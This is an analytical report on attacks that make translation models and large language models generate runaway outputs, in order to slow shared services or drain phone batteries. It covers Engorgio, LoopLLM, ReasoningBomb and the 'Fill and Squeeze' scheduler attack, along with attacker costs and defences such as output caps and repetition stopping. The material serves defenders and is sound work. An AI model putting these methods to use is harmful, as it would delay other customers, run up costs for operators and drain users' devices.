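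At least one timing is also clearly wrong or distorted. Two inserted characters raised the AllenAI model's steps by a factor of 1.8, its CPU energy by 2.3 and its GPU latency by 2.0, but its CPU latency by 10.4. With three insertions, the CPU latency factor fell to 2.4. Something else was probably using the processor during the measurement, and averaging over three runs did not remove the effect, so step counts are safer to compare.

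In their abstract, Feng and colleagues report that one change increases latency by 325% to 3,244%. In their results section, they report an increase of 100% to 776% in CPU latency for the translation models, with individual entries from 12% to 3,154%. Quoting only the abstract would greatly overstate the risk for a model like FairSeq.

Even step counts can be misleading for models without a separate encoder. After a single token change, Flan-T5, a general text model with a separate encoder, took about 13 times as many steps and about 13 times as much CPU time. LaMini-GPT, which has no separate encoder, took 4.7 times as many steps but 26 times as much CPU time. Feng and colleagues mention that models without a separate encoder return the prompt as part of their output. If the step count included the prompt, the starting count would be much higher and the growth would look smaller than it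 was. Testers should therefore count only newly generated tokens.

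## Deciding whether long outputs would harm a service or a device

How much a long output harms a service depends on who pays for the extra tokens, how much spare capacity the service has, and whether other requests have to wait for the long one. An output 25 times the usual length can go unnoticed on one system but delay every other customer on another, so an operator can't predict the effect from a laboratory measurement of lengthening alone.

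### A small request with a large cost

Public services usually limit the number and size of requests a customer can send. A sentence with one extra letter stays within both limits. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that rate limits alone cannot protect a model, because an attacker can make each request use more resources without sending more requests.

Microsoft's *service limits* for its Azure translator set quotas in source characters and no limit on concurrent requests. A customer on the S1 tier may send 40 million characters an hour, or about 222 requests of 50 characters every second. At that rate, about 44 requests are in progress at any moment if each takes 0.2 seconds, and about 1,330 if each takes 6 seconds. Both loads are within the quota.

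In classical denial of service, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses up bandwidth or connections with many requests or oversized ones, and the defender filters traffic at the edge of the network. They consider attacks that lengthen translations more similar to attacks on an algorithm's worst case, such as hash collisions. A hash table files each item in a slot calculated from its name, so a program can normally find it in about one step. If an attacker chooses 10,000 names that all lead to the same slot, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes about 50 million comparisons in total.

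A translation attack gains much less per request than an attack on a hash table. The work grows roughly in proportion to the output and stops at the length cap, so it increases by a factor closer to 25 than 5,000, and an attacker has to keep sending requests to do lasting damage. But the weakness is harder to repair. A programmer can work out a hash table's worst case from its code and make the slots unpredictable, whereas an operator has to search for the sentences that cause overly long translations, because they depend on what the model learned in training.

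### Who pays for the extra output

The large providers charge for ordinary neural translation by the length of the source. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* sets $20 per million input characters for its standard model, after a free monthly allowance. DeepL's *Usage and limits* measures usage by source length, and Amazon Web Services counts the characters a customer sends. Microsoft tells customers that the "length of the response doesn't matter."

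Translation by large language models is priced differently. Microsoft charges by input and output tokens. Google charges $10 per million input characters and $10 per million output characters.

If the translation of a 100-character source grows from 100 characters to 2,500, a customer using Google's standard model still pays 0.2 cents. With Google's translation language model, the price rises from 0.2 to 2.6 cents, a factor of 13.

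Charging for output makes an attack more expensive only if the attacker holds the account. Suppose a website sends its visitors' comments to a language model for translation. If a visitor posts a comment that causes a long output, the visitor pays nothing, and the provider passes the cost on to the website by charging it for every token.

Finding a troublesome text is also cheap. The 200,000 queries that Shumailov and colleagues sent to Microsoft come to about 10 million characters, which would cost $200 at Google's rate. Searching on a downloaded copy of a public model takes only computing time.

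For most operators, the main harm from long outputs is the loss of GPU time that other customers could have used. The electricity matters little. At the 1.72 joules per token measured on a large language model, a 512-token output takes about 0.00024 kilowatt-hours, so a million such outputs use about $50 of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues tried their evolutionary search on Azure Translator as paying customers, using ordinary, well-formed requests. They limited each text to 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000. The slowest text took about 6 seconds, compared with a stated average of 1 millisecond for natural text, so the paper's abstract reports a 6,000-fold increase. Azure's own reported response times also rose to several seconds.

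The researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft, then worked with the company to add such inputs to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Other operators can learn of the attack from the entry, but it does not limit output length.

Output length alone cannot explain a factor of 6,000. A 50-character source normally has a translation of about 50 characters, and these translations ran to thousands. An output of 5,000 characters would be 100 times the normal length, so each decoder step would also have had to become 60 times slower. To reach 6,000 through length alone, the service would have had to return about 300,000 characters.

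The error is more likely to be in the baseline. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in 1 millisecond, so a request and its answer could travel at most 100 kilometres each way, leaving no time for translation. The researchers say only that the two servers were on the same continent. Storing answers to repeated sentences would reduce computing time but not travel time. The figure may be another unit error, like the one in the same paper's table of translation times, where seconds are labelled as milliseconds.

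Microsoft gives 150 to 300 milliseconds as the typical response time for texts of up to 100 characters. An answer on Microsoft's help forum from around the time of the test, *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services* (Joy, 2020), gave the same range for short requests. Six seconds is 20 to 40 times as long. This ratio also fits the output lengths much better, since 20 to 40 times 50 characters is 1,000 to 2,000 characters.

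Even the corrected factor describes the slowest text in the pool, not a typical one. If Azure stored earlier translations, as the researchers suspected, an attacker could not keep resending one successful text. The test shows that a stranger could make a commercial translator work unusually long on a short text, but because the researchers sent single texts at night, it gives no evidence that other customers noticed a delay.

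Azure also limits how long a request can last. Joy put the maximum at 13 seconds, and Microsoft now gives 15 seconds for standard models and 120 seconds for custom models. The same text could therefore occupy a custom model for up to eight times as long as a standard one.

### The test on a telephone

On a battery-powered device, long outputs drain the owner's battery, even though there may be no other customers to delay. Chen and colleagues installed Google's T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+, a phone with a 3,500 mAh battery, and had it translate a sentence and a changed version of it 300 times each. Translating the original used less than 1% of the phone's charge, while translating the changed version used 30%.

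They describe the change as one inserted character, an opening bracket before "size". As printed, the changed sentence also repeats "of", which may be a typesetting error. The bracket is odd because their search is supposed to insert only letters and digits.

A 30-fold increase is hard to reconcile with T5's output cap. The sentence has 29 words, so a complete translation would probably need at least 40 tokens. The output could then grow at most 5-fold under a cap of 200 tokens, or 7.5-fold under the cap of 300 that the paper lists elsewhere. Inserting one character made T5's outputs 2.7 times as long on average, and the largest increase that Feng and colleagues later found for this model was about 19-fold.

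The phone may have run the model without a key-value cache, in which case an output of 200 tokens requires processing almost 25 times as many tokens as an output of 40. With a cap of 300, the factor would be 55, and a 30-fold increase in energy lies between the two. Alternatively, T5 may have stopped translating the original sentence after seven to ten tokens, which would have left room for the output to grow about 30-fold. Chen and colleagues do not give the output lengths for this test, so both explanations are guesses.

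Repeating one pair of sentences 300 times also provides little evidence about other sentences. The result is most useful for estimating the size of the effect. Each bad translation used about 0.1% of the battery, so a user who makes one unlucky typo will not notice. An app that automatically translates incoming messages or web pages is more exposed, because someone else decides how much text the phone translates.

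### A queue with one server

On a shared service, a long translation can delay people who sent perfectly ordinary text. Imagine a server that handles one request at a time and needs 0.5 seconds for each. On average, 1.2 requests arrive per second, so the server is busy 60% of the time. Let $S$ be the time one request needs, $\lambda$ the number of arrivals per second and $\rho$ the share of time the server is busy. A standard result from queueing theory gives the mean waiting time before a request starts:

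$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \lambda\,E[S]$$

$E$ stands for the average over all requests. With only ordinary requests, $E[S^2]$ is 0.25, and the mean wait is $1.2 \times 0.25 / (2 \times 0.4) = 0.375$ seconds.

If 1% of the requests take 25 times as long, or 12.5 seconds, the average time per request rises only from 0.5 to 0.62 seconds, and the server is busy 74% of the time. But the average of the squares rises from 0.25 to 1.81, because $12.5^2$ is 156.25. The mean wait becomes $1.2 \times 1.81 / (2 \times 0.256) = 4.2$ seconds, more than eleven times as long as before.

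| Share of long requests | Work arriving, if 25 times longer | Mean wait, if 25 times longer | Mean wait, if 5 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% of capacity | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 1% | 74% | 4.2 s | 0.5 s |
| 2% | 89% | 18 s | 0.6 s |
| 3% | 103% | grows without limit | 0.8 s |

If 3% of requests are long, work arrives faster than the server can do it. The backlog grows by about two minutes of work per hour, so an operator who watches the queue has time to react. The server reaches its capacity at 2.8%, or one long request every 30 seconds. Sending those 120 requests an hour, at 100 characters each, would cost an attacker 24 cents an hour at Google's price per source character.

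The last column shows why headroom matters so much. With a factor of 5 instead of 25, the wait only doubles even when 3% of requests are long. Because of the squared term, a few very long jobs increase the wait far more than many slightly long ones.

The mean also doesn't show how unevenly the delay is spread among customers. In the 1% case, the server spends 15% of its time on long requests. About one customer in seven arrives during a long request and waits more than 6 seconds on average just for that request to finish, while many others hardly wait at all.

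These results assume that requests arrive independently, that the server takes them in order of arrival, and that the long ones are spread randomly among the rest. They also assume that nobody gives up or tries again. The waiting times are long-run averages. An attacker who sends several long requests together would cause worse delays for a while. A service with many servers would have shorter delays, because one long request would block only one of them. Marian's server, which by default translates one sentence at a time, comes close to the example.

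### Sharing a GPU in batches

Larger services run many requests together in a batch. With static batching, the server fills a batch and runs it until the last output is finished. At 10 milliseconds per step, a batch of 20-token translations takes 0.2 seconds, but if one of them runs to 512 tokens, the batch takes 5.1 seconds. Every customer in the batch waits that long if the server returns all the results together. Even if it returns finished translations early, new requests can't take their places until the whole batch ends.

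A few long requests can affect a large share of batches. If 1% of requests are long, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance.

With continuous batching, the server can change the batch after every step, adding new requests without waiting for the running batch to empty. *Vesta* (2026), which presents a scheduler for language models, describes this as the usual practice on language-model servers. A runaway translation then takes up one of the 16 places in the batch, and short requests continue to pass through the other 15.

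Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how well this protects other users. They ran the language model Qwen3-8B on one GPU with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and allowed up to 16 requests per batch. Between half and three quarters of the requests were hostile and designed to produce very long outputs. For normal users, the wait for the first token rose by only 3 to 5.7%. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer, because the GPU also had to read the long requests' caches at every step.

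According to one mathematical argument, attacks through output length mostly slow down the attacker's own requests. The argument assumes that the server has free memory and is not close to full. Continuous batching shares the places in the batch more fairly, but it adds no capacity. At 10 milliseconds per step, a server with 16 places can finish 80 ordinary 20-token translations per second. About three 512-token translations per second would keep all 16 places occupied, and everyone else would have to queue again.

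### When the memory fills up

Long outputs do more damage when they exhaust the memory for the key-value cache. Wang, Fan and colleagues' "Fill and Squeeze" attack exploits this weakness in two stages. In the first, long outputs fill the cache. If the next request in line needs more memory than is free, it has to wait, and so does every request behind it, even those that would fit. In the second, short requests keep the memory at its limit, so the scheduler repeatedly interrupts running requests to free space and later has to restore or recompute their caches.

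The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. Engorgio, ExtendAttack and LoopLLM are earlier methods of making language models produce long outputs. Here, their requests were sent at fixed intervals, regardless of the server's state. The third column gives the waiting time that only 1% of normal requests exceeded.

| Attack | Mean wait for first token | Exceeded by 1% | Time per later token | Attacker's cost |
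|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 35 ms | – |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 48 ms | $1.18 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 11.9 s | 80 ms | $0.92 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 58 s | 114 ms | $0.80 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 s | 400 s | 194 ms | $0.75 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 409 s | 182 ms | $0.42 |

On Gemma3-12B, attacking the scheduler worked better and cost less. The plain-text version of the attack raised the mean wait from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds.

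The table also weakens the paper's claim that the older attacks are "largely ineffective". LoopLLM increased the mean wait twelvefold here, and the server interrupted requests more than a thousand times, so its memory must have been full. On a third model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, ExtendAttack alone raised the wait from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, more than Fill and Squeeze achieved with plain text. Continuous batching therefore protects other users from long outputs only while the server has free memory.

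The attack depended on vLLM's default settings, which include serving requests strictly in order of arrival and setting no memory quota per customer. It also needed a model of the server's timing, trained on matching hardware. Spreading the served model over four GPUs instead of two reduced the waits considerably, and eight GPUs defeated the attack. The attack cost about 40% less during busy periods, because ordinary traffic had already filled part of the memory.

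A small translation model is a poor target for an attack that tries to exhaust memory. By the paper's formula, the decoder of a base-size Transformer with six layers stores about 12 kilobytes per output token if each number takes two bytes. An output of 512 tokens then needs about 6 megabytes, or 25 with four candidates in the beam, so a 48 GB card can hold well over a thousand such outputs. *Vesta* reports 10 gigabytes for a request of 64,000 tokens on the language model Hy3. At that rate, 512 tokens would need about 80 megabytes. A dedicated translation server handling long outputs will usually run out of places in the batch or computing time before it runs out of memory.

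### From a slow request to an outage

Gu and colleagues argue that the lengthening factor cannot tell an operator whether a system will fail. They list properties of the surrounding system that decide it, and most of them can be checked for a translation service:

- **Share of the total time.** If translation is one short stage in a slow process, even a large increase may not matter. In a plain translation service, the decoder accounts for nearly all of the time.
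- **Spare capacity.** The server in the queue example could absorb 1% of long requests because 40% of its time was free. At a busier hour, the same requests could overload it.
- **Existing limits.** An output cap or time limit reduces the harm if it really stops the decoder.
- **Accumulation.** A delay that ends with the request is an annoyance. A queue that has not emptied before the next long request arrives passes the delay on.
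- **Shared resources.** Customers who use the same queue, batch or memory can slow one another down.
- **What happens to a late answer.** A shop that translates product descriptions overnight loses little if some take 12 seconds. Live subtitles that arrive 12 seconds late are useless, so a single long output is already a failure there.

Retries can overload a service. Suppose that in the queue example the customers' software gives up on each long request and resends it twice, while the server keeps working on the abandoned ones. The 1% of requests that are long then cause three long runs each, and the load rises from 74% to about 104% of capacity. Customers may do this without meaning any harm. Microsoft advises those who receive neither a translation nor an error within the maximum time to check their code and connection and retry.

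Hardware can fail too. Shumailov and colleagues report that their texts sometimes heated a GPU beyond the temperature at which it slows down, and occasionally crashed its driver. A crash interrupts every request on that GPU, including those from other users.

No well-known outage of a translation service has been traced to a deliberately lengthened output. The closest case is the Azure test, which was a controlled experiment. The lack of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because the requests look ordinary and an operator who does not record output lengths could easily mistake an attack for a period of heavy use.

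## Assessing translators built on large language models

The published attacks on translation targeted small dedicated models with a separate encoder. Most new research systems are large language models, which can continue any kind of text and translate when instructed to. They generate text in the same loop and stop for the same two reasons, so the earlier calculations still apply, but nearly all the numbers in them change.

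### How far translation has moved

At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, companies and research teams translate the same texts and the organisers compare the results. Thirty-six teams entered the general task in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that all but one used a language model, although its table lists three that used only an encoder-decoder model. In the human evaluation, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro came out best in 14 language pairs.

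For the 2026 task, WMT (2026) announced that each text would come with instructions, such as a glossary or a request for a formal tone, and that ignoring them would count as an error. A conventional encoder-decoder model has no input for such instructions. The conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes several systems in which language models work together as agents, and one built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. An automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) put the general-purpose model GPT 5.5 and two systems built for the competition near the top, and small open models near the bottom.

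Teams build competition entries for the best quality, but a commercial service also has to be cheap. Cohere, a developer of language models, calls its translator "cost-effective" in *North Small Translate* (2026). Google and Microsoft sell both conventional neural translation and translation by language models, so a customer has to find out which kind a service uses before estimating how long an output could become.

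### Source and instructions in one text

A language model without a separate encoder processes the instructions, any glossary and the source together in a single parallel pass. At the speeds measured for Qwen2.5-32B, an instruction of a few hundred tokens adds about as much time as generating a few output tokens.

However, long instructions can inflate a cap that is meant to scale with source length. If the software allows three output tokens for every token the model reads, a 20-token sentence with a 300-token instruction gets a cap of 960 tokens instead of 60, and its headroom is 48 instead of 3. An operator should check whether the software counts only the source tokens.

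The model may also treat part of the source as an instruction. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of texts chosen to be hard to translate, includes an otherwise simple source on which most of the language models ignored the request to translate or obeyed an instruction inside the text. One example in a stress test doesn't show how often this happens, but it means an attacker might get a long output by asking for one, without searching for an unusual spelling or token.

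### Output limits in the thousands

Language models often translate whole documents at once, so the cap on output tokens has to be high enough for the longest one. The two English literary texts in the 2025 WMT test averaged nearly 5,000 words, so a cap of 512 tokens would have cut off most of the translation. *Last Translation Benchmark* reports that token limits cut some translations short.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (*ReasoningBomb*, 2026) simulated a server with caps of roughly 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They write that providers of reasoning models often choose caps of 16,000 to 32,000. The table uses both ends of the simulated range for a sentence that normally produces 20 tokens of output. The times are based on 10 milliseconds per step for the dedicated model, as in the earlier worked example, and 45 milliseconds per step for the language model, as measured on Qwen2.5-32B.

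| Translator | Cap | Headroom | Normal time | Time at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated model | 512 | 25.6 | 0.2 s | 5 s |
| Language model | 4,096 | 205 | 0.9 s | 3 min |
| Language model, high cap | 32,768 | 1,638 | 0.9 s | 25 min |

The last time given is an underestimate, because the growing term in the cost formula is significant at this length. By the operation count used earlier, that term adds about 50% to the arithmetic that a model with vectors of 5,120 numbers needs over 32,768 steps.

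As with smaller fixed caps, the shortest requests allow the largest relative increase in output. Under the 4,096-token cap, a document that normally produces 1,000 output tokens can produce only about four times as many.

### Length that varies between runs

A dedicated translation model with greedy decoding or beam search gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually sample instead, and a higher temperature makes their choice of tokens more random. Kocmi and colleagues set the temperature to zero to get repeatable translations, but a service may use a higher one.

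In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how temperature changes the effect of texts designed to produce long outputs. When the temperature was raised from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of outputs from the model StableLM that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens fell from 98% to 33%, and the average length fell from 1,022 tokens to 514. ChatGLM was less affected, with the share falling from 95% to 71%.

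Most outputs in these tests were either short or close to the limit, so few were near the average of 514. Sampling also protects a service less than the average suggests, because an attacker can send the same text again. If a third of attempts reach the limit, an attacker who tries three times has a 70% chance of getting at least one such output.

### Commentary and repetition

When a dedicated translation model keeps generating past the end of the translation, it tends to produce obvious nonsense, whereas a large language model can add text that reads well. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), written at a company that sells translations, reports cases where the model explained its own work, made things up, or added an explanation of the kind a human translator might also give. The company's automatic quality checks missed some of these additions.

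Additions can be worse in languages that the models handle badly. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes translations with invented content added. In Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, the output for medical conversations was often entirely invented.

If a model adds a 40-token note to a 20-token translation, the output is three times as long as it needs to be, even without an attack. An operator should include such notes when measuring normal output length. *TransClean* (2026) provides 9,900 pairs of translations with and without unwanted additions, for testing tools that remove them. Removing a note afterwards makes the translation cleaner but doesn't save any decoder steps.

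Repetition can make an output much longer. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes language models that repeat themselves and cause unexpectedly long delays, but it covers language models in general, not translation specifically. Researchers have not yet published a count of how often language models reach the length cap when translating. A challenge set listed for the 2026 conference covers the closely related but distinct problems of refusals, hallucinations and excess text in translation.

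The best available evidence on how often these models produce runaway translations comes from the 2025 WMT test. Kocmi and colleagues give token counts for 14 language models that translated the main test texts. Apart from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before translating, each model wrote between 2.0 and 3.9 million tokens in total. A thousand outputs of 4,096 tokens would have exceeded any of those totals. Runaway translations therefore cannot have been very common, although the totals could include dozens of them. The test also used ordinary documents that nobody had altered to cause long outputs.

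### Reasoning before translating

Some language models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Every reasoning token takes a decoder step, even if the user never sees it. In the WMT test, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 16.4 million tokens and cost $251, while GPT-4.1 generated 3.5 million and cost $32. If the two models' translations were about equally long, nearly four fifths of Gemini's output was reasoning. The organisers switched reasoning off for another model, Qwen3-235B, which generated 3.4 million tokens.

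Reasoning lowers the headroom because it makes ordinary outputs longer. If a 20-token translation came with reasoning in the same proportion as Gemini's, the normal output would be about 94 tokens, and headroom under the 32,768-token cap would fall from 1,638 to about 350. Reasoning is unlikely to shrink in exact proportion for short sentences, so an operator would need to measure it. The lower headroom doesn't help the service, because the longest request still takes 32,768 steps and ordinary requests leave less spare capacity.

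A model that reasons before translating may generate thousands of reasoning tokens and then return a normal translation. A log of translation lengths would not show this runaway output, so a tester needs the total number of generated tokens, including the reasoning.

### Several model runs for one request

Some systems run a language model many times for one piece of text. The system in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate translations one after another, using a refinement prompt. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best. With eight candidates, comparing every pair once takes 28 comparisons.

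If one of eight candidates runs to 4,096 tokens and the others stay at 20, the system writes 4,236 tokens instead of 160. This is 26 times as many, far below the maximum of 205 times for a single candidate. The models also have to read the long candidate in seven comparisons, which takes about 9 seconds at the speed measured for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with three minutes to write it.

The factor would rise towards 205 if the other candidates were also overlong. This could happen if the refinement prompt includes earlier candidates, because repetition in the text a model reads encourages more repetition. A tester should therefore count the total tokens across all model runs.

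### Tests on language models in general

#### Engorgio

Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models from 2019 to 2023, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They used each model's parameters to search for inputs of about 32 tokens that make the end token unlikely. Most of the outputs reached at least about 90% of the output limit, and the paper reports that they were roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal ones.

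That range largely reflects the models' headroom. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average for the model Samantha rose from 314 to 3,952, a factor of 12.6. With a limit of 1,024, it rose from 232 to 944, a factor of 4.1. For LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary prompts already produced an average of 819 tokens out of a possible 1,024, so even an attack that always reached the limit added only 25%. (All these counts include the prompt.)

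LLMEffiChecker's small text changes, which had worked on translation models, had little effect on most of the chat models. Dong and colleagues suggest that splitting words into pieces makes language models tolerant of typing errors. This cannot be the whole explanation, because translation models vulnerable to such changes also split words into pieces.

Engorgio texts lose most of their effect on other models. Liu and colleagues sent them to ten newer models and got average outputs of 283 to 731 tokens, depending on the length of the prompt. Qwen3-32B wrote about 200 tokens, compared with 1,394 for an ordinary factual question. *ThinkTrap* (2025) found that texts prepared for one small model were largely ineffective on four unrelated newer ones. Texts prepared for dedicated translation models also transferred poorly.

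#### LoopLLM

LoopLLM (2025) gets the model to repeat itself. Its outputs reached over 90% of the output limit, compared with about 20% for methods that delay the end token. Repetition plausibly has an advantage, since loops sustain themselves. But Engorgio, which delays the end token, reached about 90% in its own tests, so the size of LoopLLM's advantage probably depends on the models and limits as well as on the method.

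#### ReasoningBomb

Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles in ordinary language that make other models reason for a long time. They tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones, Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Puzzles of up to 256 tokens produced outputs averaging 18,759 tokens. Output length varied by only about 16% across three runs of each puzzle, much less than with Engorgio.

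The paper reports that the puzzles took 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries, but this factor depends on what counts as ordinary. The reasoning models wrote an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens for the puzzles, 16 times as many as for a set of simple factual questions and 4.5 times as many as for a set of harder ones. The published factor matches a comparison with the average token count of the two sets. Problems from a mathematics competition took 12,338 reasoning tokens without any attack, so the puzzles took only 1.6 times as many.

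The models also differed widely. MiniMax-M2 wrote 30,924 tokens on average and Kimi-K2, which Liu and colleagues tested without a reasoning stage, wrote 2,689.

In a simulation of a server that handled one request at a time, replacing 10% of the ordinary requests with puzzles halved the number of ordinary requests completed per minute under the 32,000-token cap. Under the 4,000-token cap, the number fell by 28.5%. A server that processes requests in batches would respond differently.

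All three methods rely on the text a user sends. Gu and colleagues note that poisoned training data or altered weights can also make a model's outputs longer.

### What carries over to translation

Neither Engorgio nor ReasoningBomb was a test of translation, and LoopLLM's results likewise concern language models in general.

Headroom applies directly to translators built on large language models, unlike the published lengthening factors. Samantha's factor of 12.6 comes from chat answers that were about 300 tokens long before the attack. If a similar text made a translator write 4,000 tokens instead of 20, the factor would be 200.

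It is unknown whether such a text would work inside a translation request. Dong and colleagues found that the surrounding instructions can make a large difference. Adding an opening instruction that encouraged long answers, and including it in their search, raised the share of StableLM outputs that reached the limit from 33% to 83% at a temperature of 0.7. An instruction to translate might have the opposite effect, since it asks for an output about as long as the source.

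ReasoningBomb is even harder to apply to translation. Its puzzles take a long time to solve, but a model can translate a puzzle without solving it. The puzzles should therefore have little effect on a translator that keeps to its task or has reasoning switched off. *Last Translation Benchmark* shows that language models do not always keep to the task, so the puzzles' effect on translators needs testing too.

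An operator can settle these questions only by testing the complete service repeatedly, with its real instructions, temperature, reasoning setting and cap. The test texts should include ordinary sentences with small changes, sentences that contain instructions, puzzles, and text in languages the model handles badly.

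## Choosing limits and other defences

An operator can limit the harm from long outputs without knowing which texts cause them, because every output token takes a decoder step and software can count these steps. Most of the defences below use this count. Attempts to recognise harmful texts in advance have been less successful.

### The output cap

A cap inside the decoding loop guarantees that no source text takes more than a set number of decoder steps. Gu and colleagues point out that nobody can evade such a cap by disguising an input, because the cap doesn't depend on judging whether the input is hostile. It also cuts short the translations of ordinary users when they are longer than the cap allows. The operator controls how many users this affects by choosing where to set the cap.

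Like any limit, the cap saves computation only if it stops the decoder. It doesn't limit the computation needed to read the source, so a service needs a separate limit on source length.

Chen and colleagues reject low caps because they would leave many translations incomplete, whereas a high cap adds no computation to ordinary requests. They are right about ordinary requests, but the rest of their paper is about requests that run on towards the cap, and a high cap lets those use more computation.

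Their argument also assumes one cap for all sentences. Much of the variation in output length comes from source length, which the service knows before decoding starts. In their French-English data, no translation was more than three times as long as its source. If those lengths are token counts, a service could cap the output for a 24-token source at 72 tokens instead of 512 without cutting off any translation in the corpus. At the median ratio, the translation has about 26 tokens, so the headroom (the cap divided by that length) falls from 19 to 2.7. At 10 milliseconds per step, the longest possible output takes 0.7 seconds instead of 5.1.

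Translation from Chinese is harder to cap this way. The table shows the cap for a 24-token source in each of the five language pairs the paper lists, again set at the highest ratio in the corpus.

| Language pair | Median ratio | 90% quantile | Maximum | Cap | Headroom at median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-English | 1.10 | 1.47 | 3.00 | 72 | 2.7 |
| Chinese-English | 1.83 | 3.00 | 8.26 | 199 | 4.5 |
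| Chinese-Spanish | 1.57 | 2.68 | 8.50 | 204 | 5.4 |
| Chinese-French | 1.63 | 2.85 | 8.29 | 199 | 5.1 |
| Chinese-Russian | 2.25 | 5.00 | 13.75 | 330 | 6.1 |

For Chinese-Russian, a 40-token source would get a cap of 550, which is higher than the old fixed one. A multiple of 5 would give the 24-token source a cap of 120 but cut off about a tenth of all translations. A fixed cap works better here, since the longest Russian translation in the corpus has a length of 180. The service can apply whichever limit is lower:

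$$C = \min(\alpha m + \beta,\; F)$$

Here $m$ is the source length, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the source-relative cap, and $F$ is the fixed cap. With $\alpha = 13.75$, $\beta = 0$ and $F = 200$, the model can produce up to 68 tokens from a five-token source and up to 200 from any source of 15 tokens or more. The headroom for a translation of median length is 4.8 instead of 12.

These multiples depend on how the software splits text. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a ten-character sentence might be five tokens with one vocabulary and ten with another. If the Russian translation has 15 tokens, the ratio is 3 with the first vocabulary and 1.5 with the second, and a cap of twice the source length would cut off the translation only with the first. An operator therefore can't copy a multiple from a paper or from another model. One advantage of counting source characters instead of tokens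 is that a misspelling that adds one letter raises the cap only slightly, even if it splits a word into several more tokens.

The highest ratio in a corpus is also a poor guide, because one wrongly matched sentence pair can set it. A safer limit is a ratio that, for example, 99.99% of the service's own translations stay below. A service that translates a million sentences a day would then cut off about 100 of them, few enough to run again at low priority with a higher cap. These second runs need a small, separate budget, or an attacker could get the higher cap every time.

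### Time limits

A time limit covers delays that a step limit misses, such as those caused by another program using the same GPU. Gu and colleagues note that a time limit replaces a late result with a missing or partial one.

A time limit can hurt ordinary users most when the server is under attack. If heavy load slows each step from 10 to 40 milliseconds, a two-second limit allows only 50 tokens instead of 200. The service then starts cutting off normal translations of 60 tokens. An attacker could therefore make other people's translations fail by slowing the server.

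For this reason, the output cap should be the main limit. The time limit can be well above the time a capped output normally takes, measured from the start of decoding. Time spent waiting in the queue needs a separate limit.

### Stopping on repetition

Many runaway outputs are repetitive, so a service can stop them before they reach the cap. The serving program vLLM has an option that ends an output when a pattern of tokens has repeated a chosen number of times. The option is off by default, and vLLM's separate settings for beam search don't include it. If the limit is five occurrences and a four-token phrase starts repeating after 20 normal tokens, the output stops at 40 tokens.

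The rule isn't guaranteed to stop long outputs that don't repeat exactly. *Breaking the Loop* describes a language model that wrote the same instructions for creating a database table over and over, changing only the table's name. The rule can also stop correct translations of song choruses or forms with many identical entries. A service could reduce such errors by allowing as many repetitions as the source contains.

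A stricter method, n-gram blocking, forbids any token that would complete a sequence of $n$ tokens already in the output. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, tested it on models that read images and text. With manipulated images, every output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 4,096 tokens long. Blocking cut the average length to 40 tokens and removed the loops. A fixed cap cut the average to 62 tokens but left every output repetitive.

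Yet *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports that n-gram blocking and penalties on repeated tokens did not keep the same model's outputs below the limit under a different attack. This is probably because blocking rules out one continuation but does not make the model choose the end token, so it can continue with different text. Blocking also harms translation. With $n = 3$, a translation could not contain "the Security Council" twice if each word is one token. Ending an output after many repetitions is less damaging than forbidding a phrase's second occurrence.

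Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also propose weakening values inside the model that change unusually when it repeats itself. This reduced the share of looping outputs by 57% on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 80.5% to 80.0%. However, the method needs access to the model's internals and example attacks to calibrate it. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 60% of outputs still looped under one of the text attacks.

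### Splitting long inputs and limiting the total

A service can limit the effect of a runaway translation to one sentence by splitting the document and translating each sentence separately. The other sentences still come out normally, but the model loses context between sentences, for example when a pronoun refers to something in the previous one.

Splitting can also raise the total limit. Under a fixed cap of 512 tokens, a 100-token text can produce up to 512 output tokens if it is translated whole, but 2,560 if the service splits it into five sentences. A cap strictly proportional to source length avoids this. If the cap is three times the source length, the total limit is 300 tokens either way. Adding a constant to the cap brings the problem back on a smaller scale. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, an attacker who sends 25 two-token sentences can get up to 14 output tokens for each,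 or 350 in total, instead of the 110 allowed for one 50-token sentence. The service therefore needs a cap on the whole request too.

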